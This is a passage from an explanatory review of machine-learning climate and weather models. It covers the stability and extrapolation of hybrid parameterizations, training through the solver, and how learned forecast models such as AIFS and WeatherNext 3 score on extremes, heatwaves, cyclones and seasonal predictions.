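Versions with higher offline scores generally lasted longer, though the network with 88,000 weights outlasted the one with 5 million samples despite a lower score. The scores alone gave no reason to expect such large differences in how long the models ran. A gap of only 0.07 in R² separates a model that fails in five days from one that runs for ten years.

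### Early attempts

To simplify the problem, most early experiments used an imaginary planet covered entirely by ocean, with no mountains, coasts or soil. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) review this work in *A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep‐Learning‐Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization*. Noah Brenowitz and Christopher Bretherton were among those whose models became unstable in 2019 and 2020. Han and colleagues attribute such failures to neural networks' lack of explicit physical constraints.

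In 2018 Stephan Rasp and colleagues ran stable simulations of an ocean planet with a neural network trained on a superparameterized model. The network still performed well when the oceans were 2°C warmer than in its training data, but it made large errors when they were 4°C warmer. The same year, Paul O'Gorman and John Dwyer reported severe errors in the tropics of a climate 6.5°C warmer. They used a random forest, a method that finds the training examples most like the new case and averages their outputs. It can't predict heating stronger than any in its training data, which helps keep it stable but prevents it from following a large change in climate.

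Neural networks can err in the opposite direction. In the offline tests in *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020), networks overestimated how much convection moistens the air by up to a factor of five when applied outside the climate they were trained on. The simplest remedy, which several groups have used, is to include warm climates in the training data. But that data has to come from simulations of a warmer world, and those simulations can't be checked against observations.

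### Inputs that change little with warming

Another remedy is to give the network inputs that stay in a similar range when the climate warms. Air that is 4°C warmer can hold roughly 30% more water vapour. If a kilogram of tropical air contains 16 grams of vapour today, it would contain about 21 grams after such warming at the same relative humidity. A network trained only on values up to 20 grams would have to extrapolate. But if its input is relative humidity, the value might be 80% in both climates.

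In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021), Beucler, Gentine and colleagues developed this idea systematically. They replaced the amount of vapour with relative humidity, and temperature with the buoyancy of an imaginary parcel of air that rises from near the surface. Buoyancy depends on how much warmer the parcel is than its surroundings. When the whole atmosphere warms, the parcel and its surroundings both warm, so the difference between them changes much less than the temperature does. Buoyancy is also closer to what drives a storm, so conventional convection schemes use a similar calculation to determine when storms begin.

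Beucler and colleagues trained networks on simulations 4°C colder than a reference climate and tested them on simulations 4°C warmer. They also trained networks on an ocean planet and tested them on one with continents. Altering the networks' inputs kept offline accuracy high in three atmospheric models. They chose the alterations by testing them on the reference climate in one of the models, so the warmest simulations were a fair test.

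Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, compared these hand-made inputs with inputs that a network learns for itself. Their network converts the temperature and moisture at each level into three new numbers. During training, a penalty makes the range and frequency of two of these numbers similar in the present climate and one 4°C warmer. Another part of the network then learns to predict what clouds do from those two, using answers only from the present climate. The average offline R² values were:

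| Inputs | Training climate | 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and amount of water | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned by the network | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Both remedies help, but even the best network accounts for only about half of the variation in the warmer climate. In the warmer tropics, the network with ordinary inputs produces far too much extreme rain, and the one with relative humidity and buoyancy produces too little. The network with learned inputs comes closest for the heaviest rain, though Liu and O'Gorman found that it produces moderately heavy rain too rarely. This network needs examples of columns from the warmer climate, but not the correct outputs for them. In a second comparison that included heating by radiation, it did about as well in the warm climate as the network with hand-made inputs.

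All these results are from offline tests. Given that six versions of GRIST were unstable, they can't establish that any of these networks would work inside a climate model, let alone for decades in a warmer climate.

### Ten years with oceans 4°C warmer

Han and colleagues tested their network online in a warmer climate, with realistic continents. The network imitates a superparameterized version of CAM5, an American atmospheric model. They trained it on one simulated year of the present climate. They selected 2,400 of the model's 13,824 columns at a time and used all 48 time steps of each day, which gave about 42 million samples.

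The network has 22 layers. Each layer combines information from neighbouring heights, so the network can use the same pattern wherever it occurs in the column. As well as the current temperature and humidity, it receives:

- the heating and moistening by large-scale winds
- the exchange of heat and moisture with the surface
- the incoming sunlight, the infrared radiation from the surface and the fraction of the cell that is land
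- conditions at the two previous steps, including its own earlier output

It returns the heating, drying, cloud water and cloud ice at 30 heights. Training also penalised outputs that created or destroyed energy.

Han and colleagues put the network into CAM5 and ran the hybrid for ten years with present sea temperatures and ten with the oceans 4°C warmer. Both runs were stable, with no drift in total energy or water vapour. In the warm climate, the hybrid's average rainfall differed from that of the superparameterized model by 0.92 mm a day (RMSE), about the same as the 0.89 mm for ordinary CAM5. But the hybrid reproduced heavy rain much better than ordinary CAM5 did. On the wettest 5% of days in the present climate, average rainfall was 19.7 mm in the hybrid, 19.5 mm in the superparameterized model and 15.4 mm in ordinary CAM5. The hybrid also reproduced most of the increase in heavy rain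 with warming, which was much too weak in CAM5.

Three further experiments removed something from the training:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No information from earlier steps | Crashed after 28 days in the present climate and 10 days in the warm one |
| No radiation or land inputs | Stable for ten years, but the air was much too dry and there was too much rain over tropical oceans |
| Half the training samples | Stable for ten years, with larger temperature errors near the poles |

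Information from earlier steps matters because two columns with the same average temperature and humidity can contain clouds at different stages of development. A superparameterized model keeps track of these clouds from one step to the next. A network given only the current averages can't distinguish a growing storm from a dying one, so it may predict something in between that is wrong for both.

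Other networks may not need such a memory. Han and colleagues cite one study that found it helpful and another, with E3SM, in which it didn't improve stability or performance. Judging by the eight GRIST networks, luck could also have affected the comparison. But the missing inputs are the most likely cause of the crashes, which came very quickly and in both climates.

The hybrid's success in the warm climate is surprising, since its inputs include ordinary temperature and humidity. Part of the explanation may be that much of a warmer world resembles somewhere on today's Earth. When a 22°C sea warms to 26°C, the air above it becomes more like the present tropical air in the training data. Only the warmest regions move beyond that data, and Liu and O'Gorman's simplest network did fail mainly in the tropics. Han and colleagues attribute the success more to the network's design and its information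 from earlier steps. They conclude that it learned the underlying physics and not just statistical relationships, partly because relative humidity hardly changed with warming, as in the physics-based models.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. This network extrapolated well to one uniformly warmer ocean, but Beucler and colleagues found that networks trained in different ways on the same data can make drastically different predictions outside that data. The hybrid also produced too much cloud water, especially at low levels in the middle and high latitudes. Low clouds reflect sunlight, so the experiment is better evidence about rainfall than about cloud feedback. Because the researchers supplied the sea temperatures, the experiment also didn't test whether the hybrid could predict how much the planet would warm.

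### A network that estimates its own error

A hybrid model can also keep its conventional scheme for cases that the network handles badly. Heuer and colleagues trained a network on about 25 million ClimSim samples and transferred it to a version of ICON with cells about 158 km wide. The network predicts both the effects of convection and the size of its own error. When the predicted error is large, the model relies more on ICON's conventional mass-flux scheme.

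The weight given to the network is

w = 1 − (q − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀), limited to between 0 and 1

Here q is the percentile rank of the predicted error among those predicted for a set of ClimSim columns. With p₀ = 10 and p₁ = 60, the model uses only the network when q is below 10 and only the conventional scheme when q is above 60. At q = 35, it uses the average of the two.

The average weight would have been 0.35 if conditions in ICON had resembled those in ClimSim, but it was 0.67. The network therefore predicted smaller errors in the unfamiliar model than in the one it had trained on. Heuer and colleagues recognise that it may be overconfident in such conditions. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard meant to detect unfamiliar conditions. The weights do vary sensibly in other respects, with the model using the conventional scheme more in the moist tropics and over high mountains, where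 convection is hard to predict.

Training also included a penalty for creating or destroying energy, water or momentum, which conventional convection schemes conserve by design but ordinary networks do not. In a sample of conditions, the average energy error was 26 watts per square metre for a network without the penalty and about 1 for the mixed scheme. Part of the improvement came from the conventional scheme, which conserves energy almost exactly. The penalty has to be moderate, because a weight of 0.1 barely affected offline accuracy but a weight of 0.9 reduced R² from about 0.89 to 0.63.

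Even so, the original hybrids became unstable after one and a half to three years. Heuer and colleagues then continued the training with small random errors added to the inputs. This trains the network to produce similar outputs for slightly different columns, so it is less likely to amplify its own errors. They increased the noise gradually and reduced it whenever offline R² had fallen by more than 0.2. The new versions ran stably for 20 years, from 1979 to 1998, with observed sea temperatures. They had worse offline scores than the originals but were much more useful.

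The best mixed scheme improved the simulated climate only slightly. In one-year tests, the error in average rainfall at each latitude was 0.39 mm a day for that scheme, 0.49 for the conventional scheme and 0.60 for a network alone. But Heuer and colleagues had chosen the mixed scheme from many candidates because it did best on this measure. Over 20 years, the errors were 0.380 for the mixed scheme, 0.382 for the conventional one and 0.46 for the network alone. The mixed scheme's advantage over the conventional one had almost disappeared, as often happens when researchers choose the best performer in a short test, although the added noise may also have contributed. The mixed scheme had the smallest error in average surface temperature, at 0.26°C too cold, compared with 0.5°C too warm for the conventional scheme.

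Mixing the two schemes would complicate a climate projection. As the planet warmed, predicted errors might be large in more columns, making the model rely more on the conventional scheme. Some of the simulated climate change would then come from switching between schemes with different faults. Heuer and colleagues accept this risk because they consider uncontrolled extrapolation by the network worse.

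### Twelve days of training data

Sarauer and colleagues replaced a different part of ICON, the microphysics scheme, with a neural network. Their training data came from a global ICON simulation with 5 km cells that began on 20 January 2020. They discarded the first ten days, while the simulation settled, and averaged the data from the remaining 12 days over 80 km cells. The network works on one grid cell at a time. It first predicts whether any droplets, ice or rain are forming or changing there. In 81% of cells none are, and the network calculates rates of change only for the rest.

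The simulations were stable only with hard limits, which correct the output every time the model runs. These limits prevent impossible results, which a penalty during training only makes rarer. Without a rule against negative amounts of water, the simulations crashed within days. A second rule keeps the rates of change within the range seen in training. With both rules in place, the model ran for ten years, although the limits typically affected fewer than one cell in a thousand at each step.

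Applying a physical law in the wrong place can also make a model worse. When Sarauer and colleagues forced the network to conserve water within every cell, the model remained stable but put clouds at the wrong heights. The conventional scheme conserves water over a whole column, including the rain that falls out of it.

The ten-year run was no better than one with the conventional scheme, even though Sarauer and colleagues tuned both versions in the same way:

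| Ten-year global average | Conventional scheme | Learned scheme | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface air temperature | 14.2°C | 14.1°C | 14.1°C |
| Precipitation (mm a day) | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Cloud cover | 64.4% | 68.5% | 63.5% |
| Clouds' effect on absorbed sunlight (watts per square metre) | −51.3 | −57.6 | −50.7 |

The close match in temperature means little because the observed sea temperatures were an input. The clouds reflect about 7 watts per square metre too much sunlight, nearly twice the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Their geographical pattern is also much worse than with the conventional scheme.

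The short training period may be partly responsible. After tuning, both versions matched observed clouds and radiation equally well in January, but the learned scheme's error in July was more than twice as large. Sarauer and colleagues had expected a few days to be enough, because the physics of droplets depends on local conditions, not the date, and 12 days of global data include a very wide range of temperatures and humidities. They now suspect the network fitted January too closely and plan to train it on other seasons.

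The learned scheme has no adjustable constants for how quickly cloud droplets turn into rain or how fast ice falls, so modellers have fewer ways to mask one error with another. But the 5 km simulation calculated these processes with a conventional microphysics scheme, which has uncertain constants. The network learned the effects of these constants, so changing them would require new training data.

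Other groups have built different limits into their networks. Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model*, used a simple rule from the cloud model that produced their ClimSim data. Cloud is all liquid above 0°C and all ice below −20°C, and the liquid share falls steadily in between. Enforcing this rule reduced unrealistic cloud formation. Their hybrid ran for five years with realistic average clouds, though on a very coarse grid of 384 columns. Wang, Mengaldo and colleagues (2026), in *CondensNet*, identify a major cause of crashes as air that holds more vapour than it physically should. Their network corrects this while it calculates condensation, and the hybrid can run stably for decades.

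### Training through the solver

NeuralGCM's training addresses the difference between offline and online performance. Its developers at Google wrote the equations of motion so that a computer could calculate how a small change in any of the network's weights would affect the simulated weather several steps later. Hu and colleagues explain that the developers could then train the network inside the running model, using the ERA5 reanalysis as the target.

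If P is the network and θ stands for its weights, two steps of the model are

X₁ = X₀ + Δt × [D(X₀) + P(X₀, θ)]

X₂ = X₁ + Δt × [D(X₁) + P(X₁, θ)]

Training compares the forecast states with ERA5 and adjusts θ to reduce the error. A change in θ affects X₂ directly, through the second use of the network, and indirectly, through X₁. Offline training ignores the indirect effect, but training through the solver includes it and so penalises a network whose small errors grow over the following steps. In the earlier example, such training could distinguish between the network that multiplies errors by 1.01 and the one that multiplies them by 0.99.

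This method also needs no fine-scale simulation, since the network learns from a reconstruction of real weather. But it is harder to tell what the network has learned. Wang and colleagues, who built the GRIST hybrid, point out that the network's output may combine real physical processes with corrections for other errors in the model. Those corrections could be wrong in a different climate even if they are right for today's.

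The training covers only a short stretch of simulated weather at a time, so it doesn't guarantee stability over decades. Hu and colleagues note occasional instabilities. They also expect that it will be difficult for a model trained on the historical record to extrapolate to a substantially different climate. Han and colleagues report that with oceans 4°C warmer, NeuralGCM's global temperature drifted back towards its present value.

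### Progress towards working climate models

Gavin Schmidt judged in November 2026 that hybrid models were still mostly experimental and were progressing more slowly than expected. One reason he gave was that learned components fail or produce nonsense more often than conventional schemes. Another was that they are awkward to connect to old climate models, which are written in Fortran, because most machine-learning software uses Python. He invited readers to suggest counterexamples.

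The experiments above mostly support his view. Several groups can now run hybrids for a decade or more, which was very difficult a few years ago, but they have done so with prescribed sea temperatures and have rarely improved the average climate. The GRIST hybrid, a typical example, matched the strength and width of the main tropical rain band in summer better than the conventional version did, but its global pattern of summer rainfall was less accurate, with a correlation of 0.86 instead of 0.94.

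Hybrids aren't always faster, either. Han and colleagues' model is about ten times as fast as the superparameterized model it imitates but five times slower than ordinary CAM5. Heuer and colleagues' network slows ICON to about half its usual speed, and Sarauer and colleagues' slows it to a third. But the hybrid with CondensNet is faster than CAM5 even on ordinary processors, and NeuralGCM can simulate a year of the global atmosphere in eight minutes on a single specialised chip.

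Hu and colleagues regarded the difficulty of rewriting Fortran models as a barrier to training networks through the solver, but this work may also become easier. Schmidt describes a 2026 study by Koldunov and colleagues in which AI agents quickly translated a complete ocean model into JAX, a Python-based system that can calculate the derivatives needed for this training. The translation kept the model's physics intact. If this works as well for atmospheric models, modelling centres could train networks inside the models they already use.

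In November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced NeuralGCM+, a project to turn NeuralGCM into a model for long-term projections. The project has three years of funding from Google's philanthropic arm and technical support from Google Research. Ai2 plans to connect NeuralGCM to models of the ocean and sea ice, which would let the simulated ocean warm in response to the atmosphere. It also plans to add more established physics and to test the model against conventional climate models in warmer climates that were not in its training data.

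Ai2 hopes that NeuralGCM will work in a warmer climate because its network only has to learn what happens within a single column of air. This is reasonable, but the same was true of the networks that failed in warmer climates in 2018. The project's goals include simulating the past 50 years with smaller regional errors in temperature and rainfall than conventional models, and projecting water supply to mid-century in places such as the south-western United States. Ai2 acknowledges that it has not yet demonstrated reliable projections.

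## Forecasts checked against the weather that followed

Much of the direct evidence about what data-driven models can predict comes from weather forecasts, which forecasters can check within days. Since 2023, these models have overtaken physics-based ones on many standard scores. The exceptions matter for using similar networks to predict the climate.

### How a learned forecast model works

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model, the IFS, alongside a family of learned models called AIFS. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, describe a version that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Each of its steps has the form

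X(t + 24 h) = X(t) + f( X(t), X(t − 24 h), z )

Here X is the state of the atmosphere on a grid with cells roughly 100 km wide, f is a neural network and z is a set of random numbers. The network takes the weather now and a day ago and computes the change over the next 24 hours. The program adds this change to the current state and repeats the process from the new state, reaching the end of the sixth week after 42 steps. AIFS models for shorter forecasts take six-hour steps.

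Schloer and colleagues took their training examples from 41 years of ERA5, which contain about 60,000 six-hourly states. The network predicted the weather one day after each state, and an algorithm adjusted the network's 230 million weights to bring the prediction closer to ERA5. This first stage took about four days on 16 graphics processors. In a second stage, the network forecast three days in a row, so that it also learned from inputs that contained its own errors. Longer sequences didn't improve the scores.

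Surprisingly, 40 years of weather records are enough to train a neural network to forecast. An older method looked for a past day that closely matched today and used the weather that followed it as the forecast. By one estimate, that method would have needed 10³⁰ years of records. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why networks need far less, including that they fit a smooth rule instead of searching for a match and that they can apply what they learn in one region to similar weather elsewhere.

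These networks have no separate cloud scheme, and so no trigger, plume or closure. If thunderstorms over a warm sea usually heat the air at a certain height, that heating is in ERA5, and the network learns to predict it from the temperature, humidity and wind. Some models don't output clouds. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's newest model, which predicts hourly cloud cover, whereas its predecessor had no cloud variables. AIFS outputs low, medium and high cloud cover, according to *MAUSAM* (2025). ERA5's clouds depend heavily on the IFS's parameterizations, but WeatherNext 3 also learns from satellite images, which show real clouds.

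Early networks learned to give the single forecast with the smallest expected error, which becomes blurrier as the uncertainty grows. Newer ones learn to produce an ensemble. During training, AIFS-SUBS makes four forecasts from the same state with different random numbers, and a version of the CRPS scores all four together. Four identical forecasts would score badly whenever the weather was uncertain, so the network learns to turn different random numbers into different plausible forecasts. WeatherNext 3 uses a similar method to make 64 forecasts of the next 15 days.

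WeatherNext 3's training score treats each place and time separately, so it doesn't directly penalise a forecast whose parts fit together badly. Rasp and colleagues found that individual rain forecasts contain hexagonal patterns from the network's internal mesh. Some temperature forecasts also jump every six hours, when the program draws new random numbers. Neither flaw has much effect on the predicted chance of rain in one town. They could matter more in a climate simulation, where each storm has to develop consistently from one step to the next.

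### Current scores

GraphCast, from 2023, had smaller average errors than a single run of the IFS but gave no estimate of its uncertainty. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenCast, a learned ensemble that was more skilful than ECMWF's physics-based one, though GraphCast and GenCast are both now out of date.

Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3 on all of 2024, using a version whose training data ended in 2023. For winds, temperatures and humidity above the surface, its CRPS was about 5% lower than that of WeatherNext 2, the previous leader. This is equivalent to about six extra hours of useful forecast, gained in a little over a year, which is roughly twice the traditional pace of about a day per decade. At weather stations left out of the training data, its CRPS for temperature was up to 40% lower than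 that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in the first days of the forecast.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on which observations the forecasts are checked against. In short-range rain forecasts, WeatherNext 3 reduced the CRPS by up to 60% when Rasp and colleagues checked it against satellite estimates, 30% against ground radar in the United States and 10% against rain gauges. The network was also trained to predict the satellite estimates, so the 60% figure partly measures how well it imitates its training data. The scores for different amounts of rain stop at 4 mm in six hours because heavier rain was too rare to score reliably, so they provide no evidence about floods.

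Rasp and colleagues also compared the leading systems in real time from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Above the surface, WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better than the latest AIFS ensemble in the first week. The test was short, but Google reports that Brightband, which independently scores forecasts as they come in, also ranks WeatherNext 3 first.

AIFS generally beats the IFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports a gain of about one day in forecasts of sunlight reaching the ground, measured against satellite observations. This is indirect evidence about its cloud forecasts, because clouds cause most of the day-to-day variation in sunlight. But *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that, before any statistical correction, ECMWF's IFS ensemble was substantially better than its AIFS ensemble at predicting wind speed 10 metres above the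 ground at every range.

The learned models in these comparisons also get some help from physics. AIFS and WeatherNext 3 start from an analysis, an estimate of the current atmosphere that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a short IFS forecast. WeatherNext 3 also uses recent satellite images, but it still needs the analysis.

### Record-breaking weather

Average scores mostly reflect performance on ordinary days. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead tested forecasts of weather more extreme than anything in the training data. For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the most extreme values in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They collected every case in 2020 that broke these records, including about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records.

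Over the whole year, GraphCast and another network, FuXi, predicted temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's detailed single run of the IFS. For record-breaking weather, HRES was better than all the networks at nearly every forecast range. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the values the networks can predict. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) covers the study for Carbon Brief.

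*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison is unfair because the two kinds of forecast have different aims. Suppose that 36°C and 42°C are equally likely in a place where the record is 40°C. A network trained on squared error predicts the average, 39°C, so it never forecasts a record. A single physics-based run predicts one temperature or the other, so it forecasts a record half the time.

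This explains why the networks predicted too few records, but not why their errors were larger than those of HRES. If the temperature reaches 42°C, the network's error is 3°C. A run that picks one of the two temperatures at random is right half the time and 6°C too low otherwise, so its root-mean-square error is 4.2°C. Blurring alone should therefore have given the networks smaller errors than HRES, even on record days. The gap was also widest at short range, where blurring is weakest. Either HRES had information that the networks lacked, perhaps from its finer grid, or the networks were bad at extrapolating.

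Wessel and colleagues' own test avoids the problem by comparing ensembles. They used forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from GenCast, WeatherNext 2 and the IFS, plus a version of the IFS ensemble with a standard statistical correction:

| Forecasts of record heat | IFS ensemble | Corrected IFS | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over the IFS in predicting whether a record occurs, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
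| Observed records for each one forecast, three days ahead (ideal: 1) | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records hotter than every member of the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

London's heat on 19 July 2022 was one of the cases the IFS missed. Three and a half days earlier, every member of its ensemble had predicted too low a temperature.

The learned ensembles clearly did best overall, so data-driven models don't inevitably fail on records. But the correction removed most of the IFS's missed records, so many of those misses came from a simple fault in its surface temperatures rather than a failure to simulate heatwaves. The records were also local. A record for Britain might be an ordinary temperature in Spain, so forecasting one doesn't show that a network can handle heat that appears nowhere in its training data.

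### Heatwaves two weeks ahead

Networks that produce a single forecast do worse at longer ranges. Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, tested six of them on forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead during six major heat events since 2021. FuXi had the smallest average error over the world's land, 8% below that of climatology. But it achieved this partly by predicting smooth, nearly average temperatures, and at most ranges it identified fewer than 10% of the places with extreme heat. It still classified about 95% of places correctly as extreme or not, but a forecast that never predicts extreme heat also scores 95% because such heat is rare.

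AIFS kept more realistic detail. It predicted 18% of the extreme heat ten days ahead and 11% fifteen days ahead, more than the other networks, but the IFS predicted more at every range. In the regions affected by the six events, the IFS predicted about as much at 15 days as AIFS did at 10, though AIFS had the smallest temperature errors. A health service might therefore prefer AIFS for predicting whether a city will be unusually warm, but the IFS if its main concern is missing a dangerous heatwave. Decancq and colleagues left out learned ensembles, so their results don't show how GenCast or WeatherNext would perform at this range.

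### Storms stronger than any in training

Tropical cyclones show more directly whether networks can extrapolate. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a network on storms stronger than any in its training data, and it couldn't forecast their full strength. Zhang and colleagues cite several other studies in which networks tracked cyclones well but underestimated the strength of the most intense ones.

Newer models have improved on this. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones by three learned ensembles. The two that run operationally outperformed the IFS ensemble by more near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But the range of storm strengths in their forecasts remained close to that in ERA5, whose 31 km forecast model is too coarse to represent the core of an intense cyclone properly. WeatherNext 3 also learns from a separate archive of observed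 cyclones that includes measured wind speeds. That should help with storms like those in the archive, but it doesn't answer Sun and colleagues' question about stronger storms, which a warmer climate may produce.

### Errors that grow too slowly

Very small errors grow fastest in the real atmosphere, but Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that they don't in Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same in several other networks. When they made tiny changes to the starting state of a physics-based model, the differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the networks, tiny differences grew at the same slow rate as large ones. Errors in the networks therefore follow Lorenz's doubling rule, which sets no fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. GraphCast's 33-day forecasts may not show the limit for the real atmosphere.

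Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. Physics-based models can't do this, because reversing friction and mixing makes small errors grow very rapidly. A network trained on ERA5 had useful skill for 6.5 days backwards, compared with 9.1 days forwards.

Their explanation is that the training data leave out most of the small, fast motions through which errors spread. They tested this on a set of equations by Lorenz in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables gave good forecasts, and their errors grew slowly. Networks with the same design trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

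Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. It consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Small errors grew much faster in the one-hour network, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network. This evidence is weaker, because the one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps and each step adds error. The one-hour network also produced small-scale variations that hardly exist in ERA5. The test with Lorenz's equations is cleaner but much further from real weather.

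If the explanation is right, these models forecast so well partly because their errors grow slowly. They learn the average effect of small motions on large ones, as a parameterization does, without the errors the small motions would introduce. Hassanzadeh and colleagues expect the missing detail to matter more in long climate simulations. They note that networks trained on coarse output from detailed climate models can reproduce many of the original statistics, but that simple learned models with missing variables have failed to reproduce responses to forcing.

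### Three to six weeks ahead

Beyond two weeks, forecasters predict weekly averages instead of daily weather. Schloer and colleagues tested AIFS-SUBS on the years 2007 to 2011, which they had excluded from its training. It was about as skilful as the IFS in weeks two to six and used about 200 times less energy, though on a coarser grid. Its clearest advantage was in tropical clouds. The infrared heat escaping to space shows where the tall storms of the Madden-Julian oscillation are, and AIFS-SUBS predicted this pattern usefully for 33 days, compared with 25 for the IFS. But five years contain few of these episodes, and the network had trained on years both before and after the test period.

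A stricter test is ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, in which teams submit forecasts every week before anyone knows the outcome. They predict temperature, pressure and precipitation three and four weeks ahead, as probabilities for five categories that are equally likely under climatology. The scores measure skill relative to climatology. Between August 2025 and February 2026, a version of AIFS-SUBS, a learned model, scored about the same as the IFS on average. The IFS was better for temperature and the learned model for precipitation in week three.

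The winner of the first season combined both approaches. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues describe their entry, MicroDuet, in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026). It starts from ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and applies two corrections. The first adjusts the probabilities for each place and date, using what it learned from comparing past forecasts with what happened. The second blends in recent weather and climatology. MicroDuet came first for every variable in both weeks, ahead of 34 teams and six national and international forecasting centres.

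The scores were low. MicroDuet's skill for precipitation was 0.06 to 0.07, and all six centres' precipitation forecasts were worse than climatology. Averaged over all three variables, AIFS-SUBS scored 0.03 in 2025. Gains this small can still help someone who makes similar decisions every week, such as a reservoir operator, but they would rarely change what anyone expects for a particular week.

### Monsoons and seasons

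In 2025, a project led by India's agriculture ministry used two learned models to give 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon rains would reach their area. Most public forecasts had covered only the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the southern tip of India, which is of limited use to farmers far to the north. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how researchers compared six models on local onset dates to help choose the two. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the design of the forecasts.

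The case for trusting these forecasts rests mainly on that comparison, because the 2025 season alone can't verify them well. A stalled monsoon arrives late in thousands of neighbouring villages at once, so one season provides far fewer independent tests than the number of farmers suggests. It also takes many seasons to check whether a forecast was right to give a 70% chance of rain by a certain date.

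Kent and colleagues (2025) tested seasonal forecasts from ACE2, the Allen Institute's emulator, on 23 northern winters. They compared its forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a shifting pattern of air pressure that strongly affects whether European winters are mild and wet or cold and dry, with observations. The Met Office's *Machine learning model demonstrates promising seasonal forecasting capability* reports a correlation of just under 0.5, while physics-based models typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. With only 23 winters, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75. ACE2 is therefore a credible seasonal forecaster, but this test is too small to rank it against the physics-based models.

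The skill of seasonal forecasts comes largely from the ocean, which most learned weather models don't simulate. In *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2026) ran GenCast for whole seasons. It had little skill relative to climatology when they carried the initial ocean conditions forward. When they instead supplied the ocean's changes through the season, which a real forecast would have to predict, GenCast's probabilities were about as reliable as those of ECMWF's physics-based seasonal system.

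### The signal-to-noise paradox

Seasonal forecasts of the NAO have a strange property. The average of an ensemble should predict the ensemble's own members at least as well as it predicts reality, because the members follow exactly the same rules. In several physics-based systems, it predicts reality better. Comer (2026), in *Seasonal Predictions of the Winter North Atlantic Oscillation*, describes this as the signal-to-noise paradox. Forecasters measure it with the ratio of predictable components:

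RPC = r(average, reality) / r(average, one member)

Here r is a correlation, and a value above 1 indicates the paradox.

Suppose a predictable signal, such as the influence of sea temperatures, causes 36% of the real variation in the NAO but only 4% of the variation in each simulation. The average of a very large ensemble isolates the signal. Its correlation with reality is √0.36, or 0.6, while its correlation with a single simulation is √0.04, or 0.2, so the RPC is 3. The weak simulated signal doesn't lower the correlation with reality, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the anomalies.

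A weak signal is hard to separate from chance variations. In this example, the expected correlation with reality would be only 0.33 with ten members, rising to 0.54 with 100. This is why larger ensembles make better NAO forecasts, as Comer notes. Because the signal is weak, the raw ensemble average also predicts small anomalies when the real ones are large.

Researchers disagree about how paradoxical this is. *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) discusses work that treats it as ordinary underconfidence about strong NAO events. Chance may also contribute. In *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, Roberts and Vitart (2024) found high ratios at some ranges in forecasts from 80 starting dates, but ratios of about 1 at every range in an extended set of past forecasts. Their result applies to forecasts a few weeks ahead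 and does not explain the winter forecasts.

The cause matters for climate projections. If simulated winds respond too weakly to sea temperatures, they may also respond too weakly to greenhouse gases. A model could then predict global warming correctly but underestimate the change in Europe's winter rainfall.

### From forecasts to projections

Forecast skill is good evidence that a model represents fast processes well. Storms, fronts and the daily heating of the land will still exist in a warmer climate, and a physics-based model that forecasts them well will use the same equations there. But forecasts hardly test the slow changes in the planet's energy that determine how much it warms. Suppose errors in a model's clouds make the simulated planet absorb 1 watt per square metre too much, which would eventually warm it by nearly 0.8°C. Over ten days, the extra energy could warm the air by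 only about 0.09°C, far less than the usual error of a ten-day forecast.

Learned forecast models may not respond to carbon dioxide. WeatherNext 3's inputs don't include the carbon dioxide concentration, so doubling it would not change the calculation. This doesn't make a 15-day forecast less accurate, because the concentration barely changes in that time and the starting state already reflects its effects so far.

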